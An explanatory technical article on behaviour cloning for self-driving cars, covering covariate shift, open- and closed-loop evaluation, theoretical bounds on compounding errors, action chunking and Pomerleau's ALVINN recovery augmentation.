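# Covariate shift and causal confusion in imitation learning for driving, and why recorded logs underrepresent dangerous situations

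## Learning to drive from recordings

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recorded examples of someone performing it. For driving, the recordings come from cars driven by competent people, and the program is meant to respond to the road as they would. The idea goes back to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN used a small neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. The chip maker NVIDIA did the same in 2016 with a far larger network, DAVE-2. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes both systems as pioneering but weak in rare situations and unfamiliar surroundings.

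Learning to drive from recordings is attractive partly because good driving is hard to specify. Nobody has written down a full set of rules for it, and attempts to express it as a numerical reward tend to leave loopholes for an optimiser to exploit. Letting a novice program learn by trial and error on public roads would also be dangerous. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give similar reasons for teaching robots by demonstration, which can be easier and safer than specifying the task.

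### Terms

The *ego vehicle* is the car the program controls. At each moment its sensors produce an *observation*, which includes camera images, sometimes a laser scan, and usually the car's own speed and recent motion. An observation leaves out part of the state of the world, such as a cyclist behind a parked van or what the driver ahead intends to do. A *policy* is a function that takes an observation and returns an *action*. In the general theory, as set out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), a policy assigns a probability to every possible action, but many driving policies return a single action.

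Driving models define actions differently. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, built a policy that sets throttle, brake and steering twenty times a second. The model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) instead outputs a path of 64 future positions and headings of the ego vehicle, a tenth of a second apart. The path is encoded as accelerations and curvatures so that a real car could follow it. *Trajectory* can mean either a planned path like this or the whole sequence of situations and actions in a drive.

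The *expert* is the driver whose behaviour the policy copies, usually a human but in simulators often another program. A *log* is a recording of the sensor data, the ego vehicle's motion and the motion of other road users during real driving. For training, engineers split the log into pairs, each with an observation and what the expert did next.

Policies also differ in how much their input is processed beforehand. Some take raw camera images and must learn during training what a kerb or a brake light looks like. Others take a map of the scene, typically a view from above with the lanes, vehicles and route drawn in. A separate perception system or a simulator supplies this map. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) uses such a bird's-eye view. Kieto's policy combines camera images and a laser scan with lane positions from the simulator's own map. Both studies use CARLA, an open-source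 driving simulator with its own towns, traffic and simulated sensors.

A policy given a perfect map cannot fail by misreading an image, so its results reveal little about perception. However, a few lines of geometry can redraw the map as seen from a car half a metre to the left, while producing the matching photograph is a hard problem.

### The cloning objective and held-out error

Behaviour cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning: supervised learning of the expert's actions, with no interaction during training. Write the log as M pairs $(o_j, a_j)$ of observation and expert action, and let $\pi_\theta$ be a policy whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers θ, in practice the weights of a neural network. Training looks for

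$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_j),\, a_j\big)$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action lies from the expert's. For continuous controls a common choice is the squared distance, $\|\pi_\theta(o_j)-a_j\|^2$. If the expert set the steering to 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the policy returned 0.13, that pair contributes 0.0009. The training program then changes θ in small steps, each of which lowers the average over a random batch of pairs.

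Every pair counts equally in this sum, so common situations dominate it. Kieto collected a balanced mix of left turns, right turns and straight runs, but 89 per cent of the training examples were still straight driving, because even a recording of a turn consists mostly of the approach and the exit. The expert was braking in 2 per cent of the examples, so a policy that never braked would match the expert's use of the brake exactly in the other 98 per cent.

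The sum also doesn't depend on the order of the pairs, so shuffling them leaves the best θ unchanged. The formula doesn't represent the effect of a driver's actions on what the car's camera records a moment later.

Squared error also causes problems when drivers act differently in the same situation. If some drivers in the log go left at a fork and others go right, the action with the lowest average loss is the mean of the two, which steers toward the divider. Machado and Antonelo, like a number of other recent researchers, use diffusion models, which learn the full distribution of expert actions and sample one from it. This corrects a poor choice of loss but doesn't supply the missing feedback.

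Practitioners test whether a model generalizes by training it on part of the data and measuring its average loss on the rest. This works well in most supervised learning because the model's predictions don't affect which inputs it receives next. For example, whether a program correctly classifies a photograph of a skin lesion on Monday has no bearing on which photograph arrives on Tuesday. If the clinic's patients stay much the same, the held-out and future photographs come from the same distribution, so the average error on a large held-out sample is a good estimate of the average error in use. Gammelli and colleagues identify this shared distribution as an assumption of ordinary supervised learning that often fails in imitation learning.

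In driving it fails because each action helps to determine the next observation. Let $d_E$ be the distribution of observations that arises when the expert drives and $d_\pi$ the one that arises when the policy drives. Held-out error estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim d_E}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(o),\,a)\big]$$

while a passenger's safety depends on how the policy acts under $d_\pi$. The two distributions coincide if the copy is perfect. If it is not, they can part company by an amount that the held-out error does not reveal, and holding back more human driving only gives a sharper estimate of the quantity above.

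Kieto found out how well two policies drove only by testing them in closed loop. On held-out frames, the later policy's steering differed from the expert's by about 0.013 on average, but Kieto notes that this does not establish an ability to drive. The held-out frames also came from later moments of the same recordings, which made the test easier than one on new roads. In CARLA with no other traffic, the policy then drove for hours without a collision, on its training routes and on others. This is an observation from Kieto's own runs, not a measured failure rate, but it counts against the idea that cloning never works. The earlier policy, trained on roughly seven minutes of demonstrations, also followed the road but crashed in about one run in ten.

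### Covariate shift, open loop and closed loop

Statisticians call the inputs to a prediction *covariates*. The joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y factors as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change between training and use. *Covariate shift* means that $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. If a policy trained on logs from dry California is used in Norway in January, its camera images will be quite unlike those in the logs. The correct response to an icy bend hasn't changed, but the logs contain no examples of it.

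Covariate shift calls for more data from underrepresented situations, but the existing data remain correct. Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right illustrates a different problem. The roads looked much the same the next morning, but the correct way to drive on nearly all of them had changed, so any driving data recorded before the switch would have been wrong.

Gammelli and colleagues use the term for a mismatch between training and deployment inputs, without spelling out the second condition, but the case that concerns them is peculiar to imitation. Nobody has moved the car to Norway. The policy brings the mismatch about by its own small errors. (The separation between the two kinds of change is clean only if the observation holds everything the expert acted on. If the human braked for something outside the camera's view, the best answer given the image alone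 can differ from one set of drives to another.)

Suppose a policy's steering is slightly off and would carry the car 20 cm to the left of the lane centre over the next second. In *open-loop* evaluation, the test software feeds the policy a logged frame, compares its action with the expert's, records a small error and goes on to the next logged frame without applying the policy's action. That frame came from the human's car, which was in the middle of the lane, so the test doesn't show the drift that the error would have caused.

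In *closed-loop* evaluation, the policy drives the car on a road or in a simulator. If the car drifts 20 cm to the left in one second, the policy's next observation comes from that position. If the log contains few frames from there, the policy may not steer back, and the car may drift another 20 cm in the next second. A 1.9 m wide car centered in a 3.5 m lane has 80 cm to spare on each side, so four seconds of this drift would put its wheels on the line.

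The same distinction applies to training. Behaviour cloning is open-loop training. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes most training recipes for autonomous vehicles as open-loop, although the cars always operate in closed loop.

A common compromise in testing is *log replay*, a simulation that starts from a recorded scene, lets the policy drive the ego vehicle and moves everyone else along their recorded paths. The policy's actions determine its later observations, so the loop is closed for the ego vehicle, but the other cars will not brake for it. Terminology varies, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the replay of recorded data "open-loop simulation" because the surrounding traffic does not react to the car.

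### Imitation in late 2026

Imitation learning is still a common starting point for training a driving policy, but the most heavily funded systems now use other training methods as well. Xu and colleagues list covariate shift and the scarcity of critical events among the structural limits of imitation learning, along with its dependence on expert data that are costly to collect and uneven in quality.

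The amounts of data differ enormously. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models turn camera video into a planned path and a written explanation of it. The largest was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of multi-camera driving, according to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). That is about thirteen years of nonstop driving. The largest model's predecessors, Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, were trained on 80,000 hours. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), the company keeps these training sets private and publishes a separate collection of about 1,700 hours.

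In November 2026 the research group KE:SAI released a camera-only policy trained mostly on NVIDIA's smaller public collection, together with its data, code and full training recipe. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) puts the training data at about 1,800 hours, all public. Training uses imitation alone, in stages meant to discourage shortcuts, and takes less than a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The policy outperformed both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, with around a fortieth of their driving data. About seven hours of its training data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to believe that hours of recording alone determine how well a policy drives.

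NVIDIA no longer relies on copying alone. It trains its Alpamayo models on recordings with supervised learning and then uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives numerical scores for them and shifts towards the ones that score well. For Alpamayo 2 Edge, a compact model designed to run inside a car, the company did part of the reinforcement learning in closed loop, with the policy driving in simulation. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that this step improved closed-loop driving performance by 48.9 per cent over the best version without it, which suggests that the model still had much to learn from the consequences of its own actions.

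Waymo also combines several training methods for its driverless taxis. The company once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving, but by the time it published *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its fully autonomous mileage far exceeded its manual data. Its engineers take episodes in which the car drove poorly, generate better alternatives and train on those. They also use reinforcement learning in simulation, and they use large models to train smaller ones that are fast enough to run in the car. Separate software checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

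Waymo gives no proportions for this mix, and developers of deployed systems seldom do. A robotaxi fleet's safety record is therefore weak evidence about imitation on its own. Most of the evidence on pure cloning comes from research systems, many of them tested in simulators.

A cloned policy's errors can put it in situations that would not otherwise arise. In a familiar situation, it can respond to the wrong cue, one that accompanied the expert's action in the log but did not cause it. It can also meet situations that occur on real roads but too rarely to appear in the log.

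## How a policy's small errors compound, and when they do not

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, proved a bound on how much a cloned policy's mistakes can compound. If the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, its total penalty over a drive of T decisions can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. If mistakes simply added up, the excess would be Tε.

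Quadratic growth in T has become a standard explanation of why cloned policies drive worse than their test scores suggest, but it is a worst case. Theorists have since found settings where the extra error grows linearly with T, doesn't grow with T at all, or grows exponentially. Driving meets some of the assumptions behind each of these results and violates others.

### Where the square comes from

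The version of the theorem given here is that of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Every decision carries a cost between 0 and 1, say 1 for each moment the car is out of its lane and 0 otherwise. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when the policy π drives for T steps, $\pi_E$ the expert, and $d_E$, as before, the distribution of situations on the expert's drives. Then

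$$\Pr_{s\sim d_E}\big[\pi(s)\neq \pi_E(s)\big]=\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+T^2\varepsilon .$$

The error rate on the left refers to the expert's drives, and the cost on the right to the policy's.

The proof is short if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Write $p_t$ for the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert in the situation the expert has reached at step t. These chances average ε, so they sum to Tε. Now let the policy drive from the same start and with the same luck (the same traffic, the same gusts of wind). Until its first disagreement it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the car is exactly where the expert's car would be. The chance that the first disagreement falls at step t is therefore at most $p_t$. The theorem assumes nothing about the policy after that, so at worst each of the remaining T − t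 + 1 steps costs 1. Adding up,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a single mistake ruins the rest of the drive. The last inequality is also pessimistic because it treats every first mistake as though it happened at the first step. If disagreement is equally likely at every step, the sum is εT(T+1)/2, about half the bound. Still, nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the cloned policy's total cost is exactly $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi_E)+T^2\varepsilon$, as if it had a chance εT of going wrong at the first step and then incurring a cost of 1 at each of the T steps.

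A drive of T steps cannot cost more than T, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 1/T. Kieto's policy makes twenty decisions a second, so T = 100 is five seconds of driving, and the bound is informative only if the policy errs in fewer than one decision in 100. For a ten-minute trip, the threshold is one in 12,000.

Kieto cites this bound for the CARLA policy, but the policy is trained with losses that measure how far its actions are from the expert's. The steering error of 0.013 is the average difference between the policy's steering and the expert's, while ε is the rate at which they disagree, so the error can't be used as ε. If any difference in steering counted as disagreement, ε would be close to 1.

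### Mistakes that persist

Matti Kääriäinen gave an example of compounding in 2006, which Ross and colleagues report in a footnote. A program predicts the next item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item and errs with probability ε. In use it receives its own last output instead. The expected number of mistakes over T steps can then be

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12 .$$

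The formula above comes from a sequence with only two possible items. Suppose the right answer is always to repeat the previous item, but at each step the program mistakenly switches to the other item with probability ε. After one switch, every later output is wrong until another switch corrects it. The output at step t is therefore wrong if the number of switches so far is odd, which has probability $\tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\big)$. Summing this probability over t gives the formula.

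With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 the formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. If the errors were independent there would be 0.1, and the quadratic bound allows 10. For a sequence of 1,000 items the expected number is about 284, so a sequence ten times as long has sixty times as many mistakes. (The bound is then 1,000, which is vacuous.)

A policy's errors can compound even when its inputs are familiar. The policy can copy as reliably after a mistake as before, but copy the wrong behaviour. For example, a car that has taken the wrong motorway exit can follow its new road flawlessly and still get further from its destination with every decision.

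### Recoverability

A different theorem by Ross and colleagues uses the error rate on the policy's own drives. Let ε now be the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert in situations that the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive, provided the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+u\,T\,\varepsilon .$$

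To see why, suppose the policy drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Raising t from 0 to T, one step at a time, turns the expert's drive into the policy's. Each increase changes one action, which adds nothing to the expected total loss where the two agree and at most u where they don't. There are T such changes and the average rate of disagreement is ε, so the total increase in loss is at most uTε.

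The quantity u measures *recoverability*, and a small u means mistakes are easy to recover from. Suppose each decision costs 1 if the car is more than 10 cm off centre or has crashed. In an empty lane, a moment's bad steering carries the car 20 cm to the left. A human taking the wheel might need half a second, or ten decisions, to bring it back within 10 cm of centre, so u is about 10. If there is a concrete barrier 15 cm from the car's left side, the same drift ends in a collision, every remaining decision costs 1, and u is close to T. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound on the extra cost is 10 in the empty lane and 1,000 beside the barrier, although the policy is equally accurate in both.

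Because u is a maximum over every action and every situation the policy could reach, one short stretch of road beside a barrier determines its value for the whole trip. The theorem therefore overstates the harm from small errors on a drive that is mostly empty lane.

Recoverability also depends on the road and the expert, and a clone may not recover from errors that the expert could. Suppose the cost counts disagreements with the expert, so that u is at most 1. A clone that errs in one in a thousand of the situations the expert encounters (ε = 0.001), but in every unfamiliar one, can still accumulate roughly T²ε/2 disagreements, because its error rate is far higher on its own drives. Linear growth requires a low error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. DAgger, the algorithm that the 2011 paper introduces, achieves this by asking the expert what to do in those situations.

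### How far the recordings cover the policy's drives

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, asked when a cloned policy can do without further help from the expert. They noted that practitioners had often found cloning effective, as with NVIDIA's DAVE-2, despite discouraging worst-case theory.

Whether a policy's small errors compound depends on two conditions. The first, *realisability*, is that the policy class (all the functions the chosen network could represent) contains the expert's policy. The second is that the expert's driving covers the situations the policy will reach.

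If the policy class contains the expert and data are unlimited, training can push ε to zero, leaving no error to compound. Spencer and colleagues call this the easy regime. In the hard regime, the policy class does not contain the expert, so some error always remains, and the policy also reaches situations the expert never encounters. They consider a performance gap of order T²ε inevitable in this regime unless the expert keeps helping.

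Between these lies a regime they call Goldilocks. The class still lacks the expert, but the expert visits every situation that the policy visits, if only rarely. Formally, the *density ratio* $d_\pi(s)/d_E(s)$ never exceeds some number C, where $d_\pi$ is the distribution of situations when the policy drives. Plain cloning then satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+\min\big(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon\big).$$

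The first term follows from the recoverability theorem. If the policy visits no situation more than C times as often as the expert does, its error rate on its own drives is at most C times its error rate on the expert's. (When Spencer and colleagues restate the quadratic theorem, they print the policy's distribution where the expert's belongs. The formula in the 2011 paper is the right one.)

With T = 1,000, u = 10, ε = 0.001 and C = 5, the extra cost is at most 50. But C can easily be larger. If human drivers are more than half a metre off centre for one moment in 10,000, and the policy is that far off for one in 100, C is at least 100. The bound is then at least 1,000, which is the maximum cost of a drive of that length.

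Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is fairly common in practice. That seems plausible for keeping a lane on a motorway, because human drivers wander a little and correct themselves. It is much less plausible for a car that has ended up facing oncoming traffic, since competent drivers' logs may contain no examples of that situation. One such missing situation is enough to make C infinite, so strictly speaking most driving belongs to the hard regime. It is more useful to think of a car as able to move from one regime to another within a single trip.

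They also found that plain cloning did very well on the benchmarks then common in imitation-learning research, because those benchmarks fell in the easy regime. Good scores on them are therefore weak evidence that a policy will drive well on real roads.

Realisability, the assumption that the policy class contains the expert's policy, is doubtful for driving even with a very large network. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) distinguishes *misspecification error*, which arises when this assumption fails, from errors due to limited data and imperfect optimisation. A better algorithm or more computation cannot reduce misspecification error. For example, if a human brakes for a siren that the policy's sensors don't register, no function of the policy's input will reproduce that action.

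### Fitting whole drives instead of single decisions

Real training sets are finite, and until recently theorists expected the square to return for that reason even when the class contains the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that it need not. The change they made to training was small and already common in practice. Instead of counting wrong actions, they used the *logarithmic loss*

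$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)} ,$$

where Π is the policy class, n is the number of recorded drives and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action a. The loss is large when the policy gave a low probability to what the expert did. Summed over a drive, the logarithms give the logarithm of the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions, so minimising this loss amounts to estimating the distribution of entire drives.

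The gain comes from a wasteful step in the older argument. Ross and Bagnell's proof limits the chance of any mistake during a drive by adding the chances at each step, which gives Tε, and then multiplies by T for the damage. Foster and colleagues limit the chance of any mistake directly, and with n recorded drives that limit is of order ln|Π|/n, however long the drives are. They also use a symmetry. The chance that policy and expert disagree somewhere in a drive is the same whichever of them is at the wheel, because until the first disagreement the two drives are identical. The argument can therefore move from the expert's distribution to the policy's at no charge. With probability at least 1 − δ,

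$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_E)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where R is the most that one drive can cost.

If a drive costs 1 when it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, R is 1 and the horizon drops out of the formula. If every decision can cost 1, R equals T and the growth is linear. As an illustration, take a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 14,000 recorded drives. The extra cost is then at most about 1 per cent of R, for drives of five seconds or five hours. (A neural network represents infinitely many policies, and the theory then replaces the count with another measure of complexity.)

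Foster and colleagues also proved that no method that consults the expert during training improves on cloning across all policy classes, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. This holds both for deterministic experts and for experts whose actions vary. It removes the classical argument for interactive methods, provided that the class contains the expert's policy and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. The horizon-free and linear rates above depend on those two conditions and on two more:

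- The class contains the expert's policy. Driving fails this whenever a human acts on something the policy cannot observe.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. Driving policies meet this, since one network makes all the decisions. With a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| would grow with T and the square would return.
- The expert is deterministic. Human drivers are not. For an expert whose actions vary, the error shrinks with √n instead of n, and when every decision can cost 1, the number of drives required can grow as T² again. A condition similar to recoverability brings this back to linear growth.
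- The recorded drives are independent samples from the conditions in which the policy will drive. A fleet that records in one city and operates in another breaks this.

In the experiments, the imitator had the same network architecture as the expert, which guaranteed realisability. Performance did not deteriorate as the horizon grew for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward held to a fixed scale. It deteriorated mildly in a top-down racing game with obstacles and discrete moves, and clearly in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex expert. The racing game is the closest of these tasks to driving, but it is still very different from driving.

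When realisability fails, the extra cost can depend on the horizon again. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert at a rate $\varepsilon_0$ per decision, cloning that minimises the number of wrong actions can incur an extra cost of order $RT\varepsilon_0$, or $T^2\varepsilon_0$ when every decision can have a cost of 1. The horizon-free result still holds if some policy in the class closely reproduces the distribution of the expert's whole drives, in a stricter statistical sense. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the recordings contain enough information to keep the error from this kind of misspecification from growing with the horizon. However, the estimator that achieves this is computationally inefficient, so it isn't a remedy for a driving network.

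Two papers from 2026 give further reasons for letting the learner interact with the expert. In one, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the learner tries to match a clean expert, but the recorded expert departs from what the clean expert would do with probability η at each decision. From recordings alone, the number of drives required grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions in a drive. With lapses in 1 per cent of decisions, that factor is about 2.7 for 100 decisions and about 23,000 for 1,000. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert about situations it has reached itself, the number of drives required grows only polynomially. The experiments concern arithmetic and mathematical word problems. For driving, the result matters to developers who hope to learn a flawless driver from recordings of fallible ones.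 The exponential growth doesn't arise if a developer is content to match the recorded humans, lapses included. Human lapses also tend to last a second or more, unlike the independent errors at each decision in this setup.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner that can ask the expert what to do during its own drives needs only to represent the expert's value function, meaning the total reward to expect after each action if the expert drives from then on. That function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. They proved that a learner with only recordings cannot rely on representing the value function alone without stronger assumptions. In simulated control tasks, their interactive method beat both cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Developers face a similar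 difference in network size when they compress a large driving model into one that runs inside a car.

### Steering is a continuous quantity

The results so far are based on counting disagreements, which makes sense for a choice such as left or right, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner that observes n exact samples of a smooth function. It can learn the function to within an error of about 1/n, but it almost never reproduces a value exactly, so its rate of exact disagreement stays at 1 however much data it has. The results of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues both depend on this rate being small. Ignoring differences below some tolerance makes the count meaningful again, but those differences still affect the car's motion.

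Simchowitz and colleagues then proved that small differences can grow exponentially, in systems that look harmless. They required the system to be *exponentially stable*. If two copies start in states $x_1$ and $x'_1$ and receive actions $a_k$ and $a'_k$, then for some constants K and ρ < 1

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\;\le\;K\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}K\rho^{\,t-k}\|a_k-a'_k\| .$$

Any disturbance therefore fades by a constant factor per step. They required this both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The expert is smooth and deterministic. There are nevertheless problems of this kind in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's situations down to a small $\varepsilon_n$, while any smooth, deterministic policy it returns must, in at least one of them, pay an extra cost of order $1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n$, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130, and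 over 200 steps it is about 17,000. (The base 1.05 belongs to their construction and is no estimate for cars.)

Small errors can compound because the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems that differ in only one direction. The expert never strays in that direction, so the two systems produce identical recordings. A policy responds to an offset, meaning a displacement in that direction, with strength k. With one choice of parameters, a policy that matches the recorded actions multiplies the offset at each step by 1.4 + k in system A and by k − 0.9 in system B. The offset shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. That requires k between −2.4 and −0.4 in A and between −0.1 and 1.9 in B, so no value works in both. The best compromise, k = −0.25, makes the offset grow by 15 per cent a step in either system, or by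 a factor of about 16 after twenty steps. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't match the recordings.

During training on the stable construction, a plain clone's validation loss fell while its closed-loop performance worsened. Random control inputs outperformed every learned policy because the system's own stability damped their effects. The negative result also applies to offline reinforcement learning and any other method that learns from the recordings alone.

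Driving matches these conditions only in part:

- Actions are continuous, as they are for throttle, brake and steering.
- The policy is smooth and deterministic and uses only the current state. A network trained to minimise squared steering error is close to this, apart from any use it makes of past frames. A diffusion policy, or one that commits to several actions at once, falls outside the result, and both did better in the experiments.
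- The learner has no knowledge of the dynamics. Engineers know quite well how a car responds to its steering wheel. With known dynamics, a developer can in principle keep only those policies that stabilise the car, and the exponential growth disappears.
- The system is stable without control. A car is not. With a slight error in heading and nobody steering, it leaves its lane in a straight line.

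For systems that may be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues proved growth of order $2^T$ for every policy and every algorithm that learns from recordings alone, provided the state has enough dimensions. A drifting car doesn't fit that case well either, because its distance from the lane centre grows roughly in proportion to time, whereas an unstable system would multiply it at every step. The theorem shows that low error on logged frames and a stable vehicle don't guarantee good closed-loop driving, but it doesn't show that cloned steering must diverge exponentially. Kieto observed hours of collision-free driving in CARLA, which is evidence against inevitable exponential divergence.

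### Ways to slow the growth

One way to return to the more favourable theory is to divide each continuous action into bins and predict the bin. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analysed this for policies trained with the logarithmic loss. If the system is exponentially stable under the expert and the policy's action probabilities change gradually from one situation to the next, the extra cost is at most of order

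$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+T^2\varepsilon_q ,$$

where $\varepsilon_q$ is the rounding error due to the bins. The growth is polynomial, which is a large improvement on exponential, but more data cannot reduce the second term. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples it, and halving the bins halves it. Cao and Xie also warn against some learned ways of dividing up the actions. They construct a case in which the rounding error on the expert's data is small and the deployed policy still loses an amount proportional to T.

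*Action chunking* can also limit compounding. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in stable systems this prevents exponential compounding without further queries to the expert. Observing less often helps because frequent feedback lets a policy respond to its own drift and amplify it.

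*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) gives rates of error growth for smooth deterministic systems. Suppose an error in the state carries over to the next step at full size, and the policy responds to it with an equally large error in its action. These errors can add, doubling the total at each step, so the error can grow on the order of $2^T$ over T steps. If the policy instead acts on an observation k steps old, it responds to a state in which less error has built up, and growth is at most of order $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For T = 20 and k = 5, $2^T$ is about a million and $(k+1)^{T/k}$ is 1,296.

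The same rate holds whether the policy executes a chunk or acts on delayed observations at every step, so the benefit doesn't come from making fewer decisions. On 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, single-step policies succeeded 69 per cent of the time, chunked policies 89 per cent and delayed policies 94 per cent. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, single-step policies succeeded 28 per cent of the time, chunked policies 75 per cent and delayed policies 52 per cent. Lazzati and colleagues attribute chunking's advantage over delay on that task to an effect like averaging over several predictors.

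Unlike a kitchen drawer, however, other road users can move unexpectedly. At 100 km/h a car covers about 14 metres in half a second, so a driving policy acting on an image that old would travel that far before reacting to a braking car. Driving models that output several seconds of path can avoid this delay by replanning at short intervals, but they then lose part of the protection that the theory attributes to acting on old observations.

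The low-level controller also affects how errors compound. Many policies output a target and rely on a simple controller to reach it. A common type, the PD controller, pushes in proportion to the gap between the target and the current state, and damps the motion. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the strength of these two responses affects how much a cloned policy's errors are amplified. Two policies with the same validation loss can therefore behave differently in closed loop if their controllers have different settings.

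For steering alone, knowledge of the vehicle can guarantee that deviations from the path die out, at least in a mathematical model of the car. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to copy a model predictive controller, a program that repeatedly plans ahead using such a model. Training keeps the network's weights within a set for which closed-loop stability has been proved. The researchers used a small-scale vehicle on an indoor track and let only networks with this proof of stability drive while they collected further data. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in perceiving the lane or decisions about other traffic.

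Simchowitz and colleagues also found that ordinary cloning is enough if the expert keeps the system stable and the situations it encounters are *well spread*. This means that their probability density varies gradually over a region that contains nearly all of them, with no direction left unexplored. If the policies are also smooth and the imitation error is small enough, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with the horizon. For lane keeping, the log would have to include the car at many distances from the centre and many angles to the road, each with the expert's correction. A careful driver on an ordinary commute produces very few such moments.

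## Adding recovery to the training data

A driver who stays in the middle of the lane never demonstrates how to get back there. Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem around 1990, when he switched from training ALVINN on simulated road images to training it on live camera images while a person drove. The remedies since then have kept supervised learning but added examples to the training data of a car out of position and an action that brings it back.

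### Shifted images and corrected steering

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes software that created 14 additional images from each camera image. It shifted the view by up to 1.25 m to either side and rotated it by up to 6 degrees, so the vehicle appeared out of place on the road.

The driver's steering was wrong for a shifted image, so each copy needed a new label. Pomerleau assumed the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead and labelled each copy with the steering that would take the displaced vehicle to the same point. An arc that reaches a point L metres ahead and y metres to the side has radius $(L^2+y^2)/2y$. If the point is 20 m ahead on a straight road, a van 1 m too far to the right needs a left-hand arc with a radius of about 200 m.

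ALVINN learned to follow a road in about five minutes while a person drove along it at 4 miles per hour. It could then drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. A simpler version, described in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used only sideways shifts, seven in each direction in steps of 25 cm. In his 1992 thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau called artificial images of rare situations crucial for reliable performance.

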